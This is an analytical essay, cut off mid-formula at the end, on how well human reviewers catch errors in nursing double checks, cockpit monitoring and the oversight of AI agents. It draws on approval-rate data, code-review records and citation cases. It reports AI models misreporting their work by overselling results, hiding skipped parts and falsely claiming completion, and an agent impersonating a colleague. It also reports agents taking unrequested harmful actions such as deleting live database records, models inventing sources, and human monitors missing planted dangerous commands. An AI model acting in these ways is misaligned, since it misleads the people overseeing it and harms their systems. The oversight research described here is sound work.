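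Optional checks did better, with the odds of an error 29% lower when nurses chose to make one. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It fits prediction 4, that people catch more errors when they regard a check as special. Nurses with less than two years' experience made optional checks more often, perhaps because they were unsure of the dose. But nurses who ask for a check that isn't required may also be more careful in general, which could explain some of the difference.

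About 40% of the doses in the required group had at least one error, so rarity cannot explain why the required checks achieved so little. The rate was this high because the researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, apart from late or early doses. Some of these departures may have been normal practice on the ward, and a colleague who worked the same way would have had no reason to object to them.

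The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nurses' time a day.

### Reviews of the evidence

The wider literature is no more encouraging than this one hospital's results. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, covers 13 studies. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked second checks to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one measured only how often nurses made the checks. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether checks were independent or primed.

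The good study without a significant result was a simulation with two planted errors, and it suggests that the kind of error matters. When the drug required a second check, all the pairs of nurses noticed that it was the wrong drug, compared with 54% of pairs when it did not. For a wrong dose, the figures were 33% and 9%. A nurse can spot a wrong drug by reading the label but has to work out whether a dose is wrong. However, the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with one than the other.

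In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are scarce but defends independent checks that hospitals use judiciously. The Sydney results do not contradict this, since 43 independent checks among 5,140 doses are too few to show whether independent checking works. The results do show that a detailed written policy was not enough to make staff check independently.

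*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies from high-risk industries outside healthcare. According to Human Reliability, the review found only nine quantitative studies and no evidence that two people detect more errors than one. In three studies of simulated chemical manufacturing, people in pairs cross-checked the automation less than people working alone and missed more of its failures. Most of the nine studies were small and used students.

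Human Reliability's summary needs some caution, because its author used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, to help summarise the research. An earlier version of the article cited a paper about checking, which the model had invented. The model had supplied page numbers and, on request, details of the paper's method and results. The author, a specialist writing about checking, missed the error, and a reader discovered it when they could not find the paper, as prediction 5 would suggest.

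### Sixty airline flights

Airline pilots also check each other, and they check automation that is nearly always right. One pilot flies while the other monitors, and both use checklists to confirm that the aircraft is set up correctly. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes what observers in the cockpit saw on 60 flights by three airlines. The observers recorded every departure from procedure they noticed and whether the crew caught it.

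| Kind of deviation | Number | Share the crew caught |
|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures | 314 | more than 35% |
| Use of checklists | 194 | more than 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | about 6% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

Crews were much better at noticing errors in flying than in checking. A wrongly set switch may light a warning or change how the aircraft behaves, but a skipped check usually has no visible effect. Usually nothing was wrong, so checking can become less reliable without anyone on board knowing.

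The 18% figure understates how well the crews did. In 137 cases, a pilot omitted or delayed a call that the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, perhaps sometimes because talking to air traffic control was more urgent. Excluding all these cases would raise the share caught to at most about 21%. Crews caught slightly more than half of the 62 errors in configuring systems, which are the errors most like a wrong AI output.

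Several cases closely fit the theory of skilled error. One airline had a few Boeing 737s that needed an extra step to set the cabin pressurisation. A first officer left out the step, perhaps out of habit from the more common aircraft, and the crew then completed two checklists that covered the setting without noticing the omission. On another flight, the captain looked straight at a switch and reported that it was on when it was off. Berman and Dismukes call this "looking without seeing".

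Pilots also found it hard to check the same thing twice. The airlines told them to set the controls from memory and then confirm each one against a list. In 48 cases they skipped some or all of the first step and set the controls while reading the list, so the list was no longer a second check.

Rank also made a difference. Captains caught 28% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers caught only 12% of the captains'. The observers could not tell whether the first officers had failed to notice or had noticed and kept quiet. If a reviewer deferred to an AI system with a good reputation, it would be similarly hard to tell whether they had missed an error or noticed it and let it pass.

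### People who oversee AI

It is unclear whether anyone has watched reviewers of AI outputs on the scale of the hospital and airline studies. Some evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who interviewed people before running their coding experiment and asked them to recall times when they had accepted an output without careful evaluation.

Interviewees said they checked less when the stakes were low, when the AI had been doing well, and when they were short of time. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless," one said. Another would not use an AI's output directly for high-priority work but accepted it more readily for other work. Some described long exchanges in which they did little except approve the AI's actions or tell it to fix whatever had failed, and one watched YouTube while a coding agent worked.

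These accounts cannot establish how much stakes or deadlines matter, because the researchers did not vary either in the experiment that followed. But they suggest that a person can take part in every step of an AI's work without evaluating any of it.

Passi and Singh observed a team of biologists and computer scientists with a more demanding task, which was to test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory work using acceptable methods. Passi and Singh attended the team's meetings and discussed particular failures with its members.

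One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method was to average each fly's speed first and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

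A reviewer who checked only the number would have been right to accept it, but would have gained confidence in a method likely to fail on the next set of flies.

In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that doesn't account for the difference can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher had a quick way to check the labels, by seeing whether the left and right legs alternated, as they do when a fly walks. This would expose a gross error but not a one-frame shift, because the legs would still alternate.

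Reading everything the agent did is not a practical alternative. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

The laboratory cases suggest that attentive experts can miss errors in difficult work. They do not show how often this happens, because these scientists were looking for faults in AI agents as part of their research, and a biologist who only wanted the result would probably check the steps less closely. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, but their fieldwork did not compare the two.

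### The case for checking some work lightly

A defender of current practice could reply that lighter checking of low-stakes work is a sensible use of limited time. Nobody can examine every output thoroughly, and a check is worth making only if the expected harm it prevents outweighs the time and effort it takes. A clinic reviewer who skims replies about opening hours has more time to check replies about doses.

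Suppose that 0.5% of drafts are wrong and a 36-second check catches half the errors. If a wrong opening time wastes ten minutes of people's time, the check saves an average of 1.5 seconds, which is less time than it takes. If a wrong dose does harm equivalent to 10,000 minutes, the same check saves an average of 25 minutes. These figures are invented, but they show why a uniform standard of checking would be inefficient.

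The calculation works only if the reviewer knows which kind of draft they are reviewing and roughly how often the AI is wrong. There is some evidence that people judge such things well. In the Sydney hospital, drugs with an optional second check had about half as many errors per dose as the others, so the hospital had correctly identified the less error-prone drugs. Nurses chose to check some of these doses a second time, and those doses had fewer errors. A former ward researcher writing for Human Reliability recalls that nurses looked more closely at a new colleague's work and at particularly potent drugs.

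#### Misjudging the stakes

The same researcher describes the "goldfish check", in which a nurse confirmed from across the room that a colleague was holding a bag of saline. The nurses joked that from that distance they could confirm only that the bag had no goldfish in it. Nurses can confuse saline with other clear drugs, so the bag is as harmless as it seems only if it does contain saline, which is what the check should establish.

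On another ward, which inspectors had recently criticised, nurses checked even the small amounts of fluid used to flush a patient's line. The researcher had not seen this at any other hospital. Staff there considered a mix-up a real risk, while nurses elsewhere thought there was nothing to check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists low perceived risk among the main reasons nurses skip second checks, along with interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

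An AI draft can have the same problem. A reply that appears to be about an appointment may also tell the patient to keep taking a drug, and a reviewer who judges it low-stakes from the first line will not read that far.

#### Misjudging the error rate

In the coding experiment, participants' confidence was a poor guide to where errors remained and where to check harder. One task was to merge overlapping room bookings, but the agent's code also merged classes that followed one another without overlapping. Only one of 12 participants caught this defect, yet their average confidence in the finished code was 4.1 out of 5. On the task with the lowest average confidence, 3.8, half the participants caught the defect. Average confidence on the tasks with silent defects barely changed after participants saw their first results, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

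For reviewers in routine work, the errors they catch are also often their only evidence of the error rate. In the invented clinic, 0.5% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches 40% of the errors, so the reviewer finds errors in only 0.2% of drafts. The true error rate is two and a half times that. If the low apparent rate leads the reviewer to check less and catch only 20% of the errors, the apparent rate falls to 0.1%, which seems to justify checking even less. Each reduction is reasonable given what the reviewer sees, but it makes the reviewer's estimate of the error rate less accurate.

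#### Lapses that nobody chose

The reply also assumes that people decide to check less. One interviewee did, knowingly accepting work without examining it and calling this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. But another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." A third noticed the lapse only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

Pilots often looked elsewhere as the autopilot turned the aircraft or levelled it off. Berman and Dismukes write that because automation is so dependable, pilots probably do not realise when they have stopped actively monitoring it.

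Time pressure can also reduce checking where the stakes are highest. On one flight, air traffic control issued a clearance that required a steeper descent. Both pilots concentrated on losing height, and the monitoring pilot omitted the call at 1,000 feet above the airport. Busy pilots have less attention to spare for checks, so some reduction may be rational, but being busy does not reduce the danger of hitting the ground.

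High stakes do not guarantee an effective check either. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 drug errors that nurses could have stopped at the second check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without recognising the error. The 29 out of 29 figure would overstate the failure if the researchers counted only errors that reached the patient, but the 14 cases still show that people can check the right step in an emergency and miss the error.

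The reply therefore holds for some deliberate choices, such as skimming a draft that could do little harm if it were wrong. It is a much weaker defence of review in general, because reviewers sometimes can't tell from the output how much is at stake, those who catch few errors will underestimate how many there are, and people do not always notice that their attention has fallen.

### Limits of watching people work

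Someone who watches a reviewer approve 200 drafts usually doesn't know how many were wrong, so they can't calculate a miss rate. The cockpit observers could count only the deviations they noticed themselves. The Sydney researchers compared each dose patients received with the chart, so they would not have counted errors that the second nurse corrected before the dose was given. Their data can show whether checked doses had fewer errors, but not what share of errors the checks caught.

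Simulations with planted errors fill this gap. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared an opioid dose in a room containing known errors and hazards. They identified or avoided a median of six of the eight errors and hazards, although only 55% noticed an incorrect drug and only 55% noticed a documented allergy. They completed a median of only one of the seven steps in the formal double check. Some of the eight items were easy to get right through ordinary practice, such as drawing up the correct volume, but the example shows that the number of completed checks is a poor measure of how many errors people catch.

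Being watched also changes how people check. The former ward researcher spent a morning with a deputy ward sister who followed every rule, then after lunch saw her wave away a colleague who had asked for a second check. Observers in the Sydney study spent weeks on the wards beforehand so that nurses could get used to them, but the nurses may still have been more careful than usual. If so, even the 1% rate of independent checks is higher than the usual rate. Observers can also affect the outcome directly. One of the cockpit observers warned the crew about a wrong heading because it might have led to a conflict with other traffic.

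Interviews avoid some of these problems, but people can describe only the lapses they know about. The interviewee whose AI invented an article remembered the incident because the article turned out not to exist. Someone who accepted a false claim and never found out would have nothing to report.

People seem to have some sense of how carefully they checked. Sixteen participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught one silent defect and missed another, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, out of five, on the task where they caught it. But finding a defect may itself make people feel they were thorough. The ratings were also of little use for comparing people, since those who generally rated themselves highly did not spend significantly more time on the tasks or run the code significantly more often.

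The participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing, but neither device's data reliably distinguished the defects they fixed from those they missed. Usage logs can cover far more reviewers without an observer in the room, but they contain even less information about what each person looked at before approving.

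## Records from AI systems in use

In practice, usage logs and incident records together provide good counts of outputs, partial evidence on error rates, and very little evidence on the miss rate. In principle, they could supply all three terms of the missed-errors formula (outputs × error rate × miss rate).

### How much there is to check

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build AI agents and interviewed 20 development teams. Their main results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use, in fields from banking to healthcare. About a quarter of the systems served at least tens of thousands of people a day.

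They report that 74% of these systems depend primarily on human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users judge whether outputs are correct. This suggests that organisations rely heavily on people, but the figure does not measure the share of AI outputs that a person reviews. Only 31 developers answered the question, and they could name several methods (52% named an AI judge). Their answers covered both testing during development and checks on live outputs.

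In some of the live systems, a person makes the final check. For example, one agent proposes fixes for failing computer systems, and an engineer decides whether to carry them out. Most of the agents (68%) take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

Coding agents can produce a lot of output between human checks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, each user instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, and a typical session had about four instructions. At that rate, a session produces roughly 9,600 words, which would take 40 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

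### What an approval rate can show

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, although it accepts that most are probably safe.

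Anthropic may be right, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. If 99% of requests are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. The share of requests that users reject combines the errors they catch with the sound requests they turn down:

share rejected = error rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − error rate) × share of sound requests rejected

Each row below gives an approval rate of about 97%. The figures are invented.

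| Requests that are unsound | Sound requests rejected | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0% |
| 1% | 3% | 100% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 70% |

The 97% approval rate does not establish how often reviewers miss unsound requests, because Anthropic does not report what share of live requests are unsound. If the share is above 3%, reviewers must be missing some, since they reject only 3% of requests. If it is lower, they could be missing all of them or none. Anthropic's better evidence for a high miss rate is a test in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

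The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or the model may have made fewer requests that deserved rejection.

Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Anthropic infers that people examine plans more closely. That would fit the claim that review fails most in routine work, since a developer may face dozens or hundreds of permission requests in a day. But people often reject a sound plan because they want something different, and they have less reason to do that with a request to list the files in a folder. A fair comparison would require knowing how many plans and requests deserved rejection.

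#### Requests that nobody sees

The approval rate covers only requests that reach a person. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. About half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that let some commands through automatically, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. If errors are equally common in sessions with and without requests, and reviewers catch half the errors they are asked about, people would catch at most about 38% of all errors.

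Anthropic also had an AI model review real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. The figure was 2.4% for sessions in "auto mode", where an automated check replaces the user's approval.

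The 6.3% figure suggests that reviewers sometimes approve seriously harmful actions, but it isn't a miss rate because it doesn't count the harmful actions they stopped. The comparison between the two modes is also uncertain because users choose their mode. They may use manual review for riskier work, since Anthropic recommends it for high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic also published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

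### Experienced users and complex tasks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. This appears at first to support prediction 2, that reviewers miss more errors as the work becomes habitual.

However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. The change could also have occurred because experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, or because some of them changed a default setting they disliked.

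People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, while 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The logs therefore show that people supervise differently as they gain experience, but not whether they catch more or fewer errors. In the coding-agent experiment, experience made no measurable difference.

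Anthropic also examined actions by agents its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of actions on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. We would expect the opposite if hard work reliably drew more human attention. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes less feasible as the number of steps grows.

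Both figures are upper bounds, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The figures also measure involvement rather than review. A person may have started the task without checking the result, or may check it later in a system Anthropic cannot see.

### Reviews of AI-written code

Programmers usually submit changes as a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can read and comment on before merging it into the main code. These comments leave a fuller record of the review than a click on "approve".

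Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied pull requests in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, when they could detect no AI-written changes, with the nine months to June 2026. In both periods, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use. The rate for changes with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when they weighted the figures by contributor.

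Volume made a larger difference. Forty-two accounts each had at least 300 changes merged in a single quarter, generally through automation. The review rate for such accounts fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects active throughout. These results fit the claim that people check high-volume work least, although many bulk changes may be simple updates that need little checking.

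Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and 46% for the rest. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. With comments per line at 46% of their earlier level and code at 283%, the total number of comments would have risen by about 30%. This estimate is rough, partly because the comment rates cover only changes that someone reviewed, but it suggests that reviewers spread their effort over nearly three times as much code rather than reducing it.

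#### Longer reviews and skipped reviews

Faros, which sells software for managing engineering work, analysed records from 22,000 developers for *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), comparing each team's periods of lowest and highest AI use. When AI use was high, pull requests were 51% larger but had only 25% more comments, so comments per line fell by about 17%. AI reviewers took part in a quarter of the pull requests and wrote some of those comments, so human comments per line probably fell by more.

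The median time in review rose by 441.5%. Faros argues that reviewers are working harder to bring poor code up to standard. However, it took the times from project-tracking systems, which record how long a task is marked as under review. A task can keep that status for days while the reviewer does something else, so a longer time in review does not necessarily mean a more careful review.

Merges that neither a person nor an AI reviewed rose by 31.3%, and by 76.3% in the more recent data used in Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026). These are relative changes, so a rise of 76.3% could take the unreviewed share from 5% to about 9%, or from 40% to about 71%.

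Incidents per pull request rose by 14.5% in the more recent data, compared with 242.7% in the earlier data. If skipped reviews were the main cause of failures in live software, the more recent rise should have been the larger one. Teams may be skipping reviews mainly for safe changes, or AI tools may have improved enough to offset the lost checks. Total monthly incidents still rose by 125.4%, since a higher volume of changes can produce more failures even when each change is only slightly riskier.

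None of these records shows how many errors the reviewers overlooked. A reviewer who writes fewer comments may be reading less closely or may be reading code with fewer faults.

### Errors in easy and hard tasks

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, describes his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often oversold their work, played down problems, or stopped early and reported that they had finished. This happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check with a program. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper and test some further ideas, it often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its summary.

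The models were most likely to skip the trickier parts, where an omission was not immediately obvious. If this is typical, errors in hard tasks are both more frequent and harder to see. Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed likewise reported that correctness failures increased with task complexity.

Greenblatt acknowledges that his use is unusual, because he often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects far fewer of these problems in ordinary programming under close supervision. He also gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

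Greenblatt's account also gives a reason for caution about success rates that AI models calculate. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, users with at least intermediate expertise achieved at least partial success 91% to 92% of the time, but full success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, only 28% to 33% of the time. An AI model made these judgements from transcripts, and Greenblatt found that AI reviewers sometimes believed misleading accounts of unfinished work. But when he asked a model directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't.

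#### Silent failures in routine jobs

Errors in routine work can be rarer and still go unnoticed for a long time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, including daily digests, and sends the results to its owner by chat. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 failures while every automatic check showed the system working normally. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

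In one case, the material for a routine digest included an error page. The language model turned it into a confident analysis of a fictitious crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent this to the owner. Wu calls such behaviour "fail-plausible" because it produces a believable report where ordinary software would produce an error message or nothing.

Only four of the 22 failures involved invention of this kind. Most of the others were ordinary software faults, such as a job that nobody had properly installed. How long a failure lasted depended on how it arose, not on how complex the code was. Failures where two components met lasted longest, because the tests checked each component separately.

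A person reading the output found about 70% of the recorded failures, while automatic tests found almost none. This is good evidence that human readers can notice what tests miss. But Wu's records omit failures that nobody noticed, so the share of all failures that people catch could be lower. The evidence also comes from a single system, whose operator classified the failures with help from an AI model.

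Wu's findings are compatible with Greenblatt's because Greenblatt describes where errors arise, while Wu describes how long they go unnoticed. Hard tasks could have the higher error rate while errors in routine jobs go unnoticed for longer, since each day's output looks much like the last. This is a hypothesis, because Wu did not compare routine jobs with hard ones.

#### Early errors in long tasks

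Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

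Wang and colleagues describe another run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

A reviewer who saw only the end of such a run would have to work backwards to find the cause. In a run of 33 steps, an error at the median point would occur at about step 6. A reviewer who checked every ten steps, as many of Pan and colleagues' agents are designed to allow, could catch it before the agent built much on it. But the contradicting evidence may be much easier to recognise when the reviewer already knows that the run failed. Also, an AI model traced the errors, and the runs came from benchmark tests, not live use.

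The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show how often long tasks go wrong or whether short ones go wrong less often. A company would need to know the number of tasks and the error rate for each kind of work to determine where most errors occur.

### Why companies seldom know their miss rate

A company can count the outputs its reviewers reject, but an accepted error looks the same in the log as an accepted correct output. To test its automated check, Anthropic could assemble only 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions, alongside 10,000 ordinary actions for comparison. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they could not include dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody later noticed.

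The company that supplies the AI often cannot see what users do with its output. Anthropic says it does not observe whether people use the code from a session or throw it away. The customer may know more, but sometimes only after a long delay. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that handles insurance approvals, whose developers learn about errors through financial losses or delays to patients' care. By then, it may be hard to trace the harm to a particular approval.

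Many developers also have no set of correct answers to compare outputs with. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed worked without one and relied on methods such as user feedback. Users can report only the errors they notice, so their feedback leaves out those that are hard to see.

Auditing accepted outputs would help, but it takes a lot of time when errors are rare. In the invented clinic, about 0.3% of accepted drafts contain an error, so an auditor would have to re-examine about 33,000 accepted drafts to find 100 missed errors. At five minutes each, that would take nearly 2,800 hours, and the audit would still undercount the errors if the auditor missed some too.

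Two of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study do something similar on a smaller scale. An AI judge scores its confidence in each output, and experts examine the outputs with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample can show how often the AI judge is wrongly confident. To measure how often the experts miss errors, the teams would need a second expert to check the first one's approvals, or a set of outputs they already knew were wrong.

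Bodkin and colleagues found that none of the leading AI companies publishes a measure of how well its staff understand the AI-written work they approve. OpenAI and Anthropic report how often people intervene, but a person can intervene because a program crashed, without having read any of its code.

The harm from missed errors is almost as poorly recorded. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is reassuring about the average action, but a reversible error still does lasting harm if nobody notices it in time.

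## Reported failures of review

When a missed error becomes public, judges, journalists or rival experts often work out how it got past the people responsible, which is rarely clear from a usage log. Their accounts can show how simple the check would have been, but not how often similar checks succeed, because errors caught in time seldom make the news.

### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent sources with plausible titles, authors and page numbers. The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York personal injury claim against an airline. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. The lawyers could have found this out simply by looking up each case. When the court and the other side questioned the citations,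 the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for defending the fakes.

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. He found 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that date. Charlotin credits most of the decline to better AI tools and does not consider the total large.

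The decline may be smaller than it looks. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May, so Charlotin added 879 in about six months. If cases arose at an even rate within each quarter, only about 700 of these were new, and the rest were older cases he found late. The figures for recent quarters will probably also rise as he finds more cases from them.

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know that AI invents citations. But Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that offers a free tool for checking citations against a collection of more than 18 million.

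Some reviews fail even when errors are not rare. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer filed papers with 23 fake citations and told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. If the fakes were the only inaccurate ones, there were about 230 citations, and spending a minute checking each would have taken less than four hours. The lawyer filed many of the fakes after learning of the problem.

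Opposing lawyers sometimes miss fake citations too, even though they have good reason to look for mistakes. Currier (2026) quotes an ABA Journal report that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to identify and report fake citations in their opponents' filings.

### Invented references in reports and research

In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented references. Deloitte should have checked them before delivery, and the department that commissioned the report could have checked them before publication. The Associated Press reported that Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, became suspicious because the report credited a colleague with a book that did not exist. Deloitte corrected the report and issued a refund, which *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) puts at A$98,000.

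Ansari mainly examines NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a company that sells a tool for finding invented references, scanned 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 and found 100 such references in 53 of them. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. One of the fakes listed its author as "Firstname Lastname", but most had convincing titles, and some included a working link to a different paper, which could have misled a reviewer who only clicked the link.

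In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) reports that the NeurIPS board said it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations, meaning material invented by AI. The board added that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper. Volume may have contributed to reviewers missing fake references, since submissions rose from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025. The fakes were also very rare. If we assume, for illustration, that the scanned papers had 50 references each, about one reference in 2,400 was fake.

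Human Reliability's 2024 article on checking cited "Single- and multi-person checking: Are two really better than one?", a paper that an AI had invented. A reader discovered the error. The article's author, a specialist in checking, had asked the same AI for more details of the paper, as the lawyers in *Mata* had done with their sources. In both cases, the second check depended completely on the first, and searching a library catalogue for the title would have been much better.

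#### A rough miss rate for references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, come closer to measuring a miss rate. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so they counted only the increase in failures since language models came into wide use. They estimated that by August 2025 invented references made up 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 0.27% in a large collection of biomedical journal articles. These rates are below the invented clinic's 0.5%.

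An estimated 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. In bioRxiv preprints that were traced to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there after publication. Both figures are higher than the roughly 40% to 70% of wrong AI outputs that people accepted in the experiments, as the low-prevalence effect would predict.

However, arXiv does not ask its moderators to check reference lists, and journal reviewers may not see this as their job. The bioRxiv figure may also include real references that the search failed to match, which a journal would have no reason to remove. The high rates therefore show that these stages offer little protection against invented references, but they do not show that reviewers checked the references and missed the invented ones.

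The trend in research also differs from the one in court. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in the Lancet that found an invented reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Publication delays could explain part of the difference, since many papers published in early 2026 would have been written with older AI tools.

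### Bulk denials at Cigna

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx to check whether it accepts the tests and treatments on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that when the system found a mismatch, company doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

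At 1.2 seconds each, the claims took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At 36 seconds each, the time doctors spend on a patient's message, they would have taken 3,000 hours. Nobody can open and read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors missed even the basic check of looking at the patient's file. Tiredness and habit are poor explanations for this, because even an alert doctor could not have reviewed claims at that speed. The arrangement is closer to Doctorow's green button, and a patient who assumed that a doctor had considered the claim would have been badly mistaken about the protection it offered.

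Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, though a patient whose claim fails may still have to pay the bill. If PxDx is a simple rule that matches codes, it could be right nearly every time, in which case careful review would change few decisions.

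ProPublica's figures do not include the number of wrong denials, so they do not give a miss rate. Appeals would reveal only some of the errors. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unexamined. Patients might also be less likely to appeal over a small bill, even if the denial was wrong.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the denials were wrong.

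### A physics paper with the wrong test

A fair comparison also needs a case in which expert reviewers missed a hard-to-spot error. In 2025, the journal Physics Letters B published physicist Stephen Hsu's *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025), whose main idea came from OpenAI's GPT-5.

In standard quantum mechanics, the rule for how a system changes does not depend on the system's current state. Physicists call such a rule linear. Hsu's paper asks whether a nonlinear rule, which does depend on the state, could be compatible with relativity. GPT-5 proposed a test involving two points so far apart that light could not travel between them in time. The test moves the system forward slightly at one point and then at the other, and asks whether the order matters. In symbols, a theory passes if

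[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0

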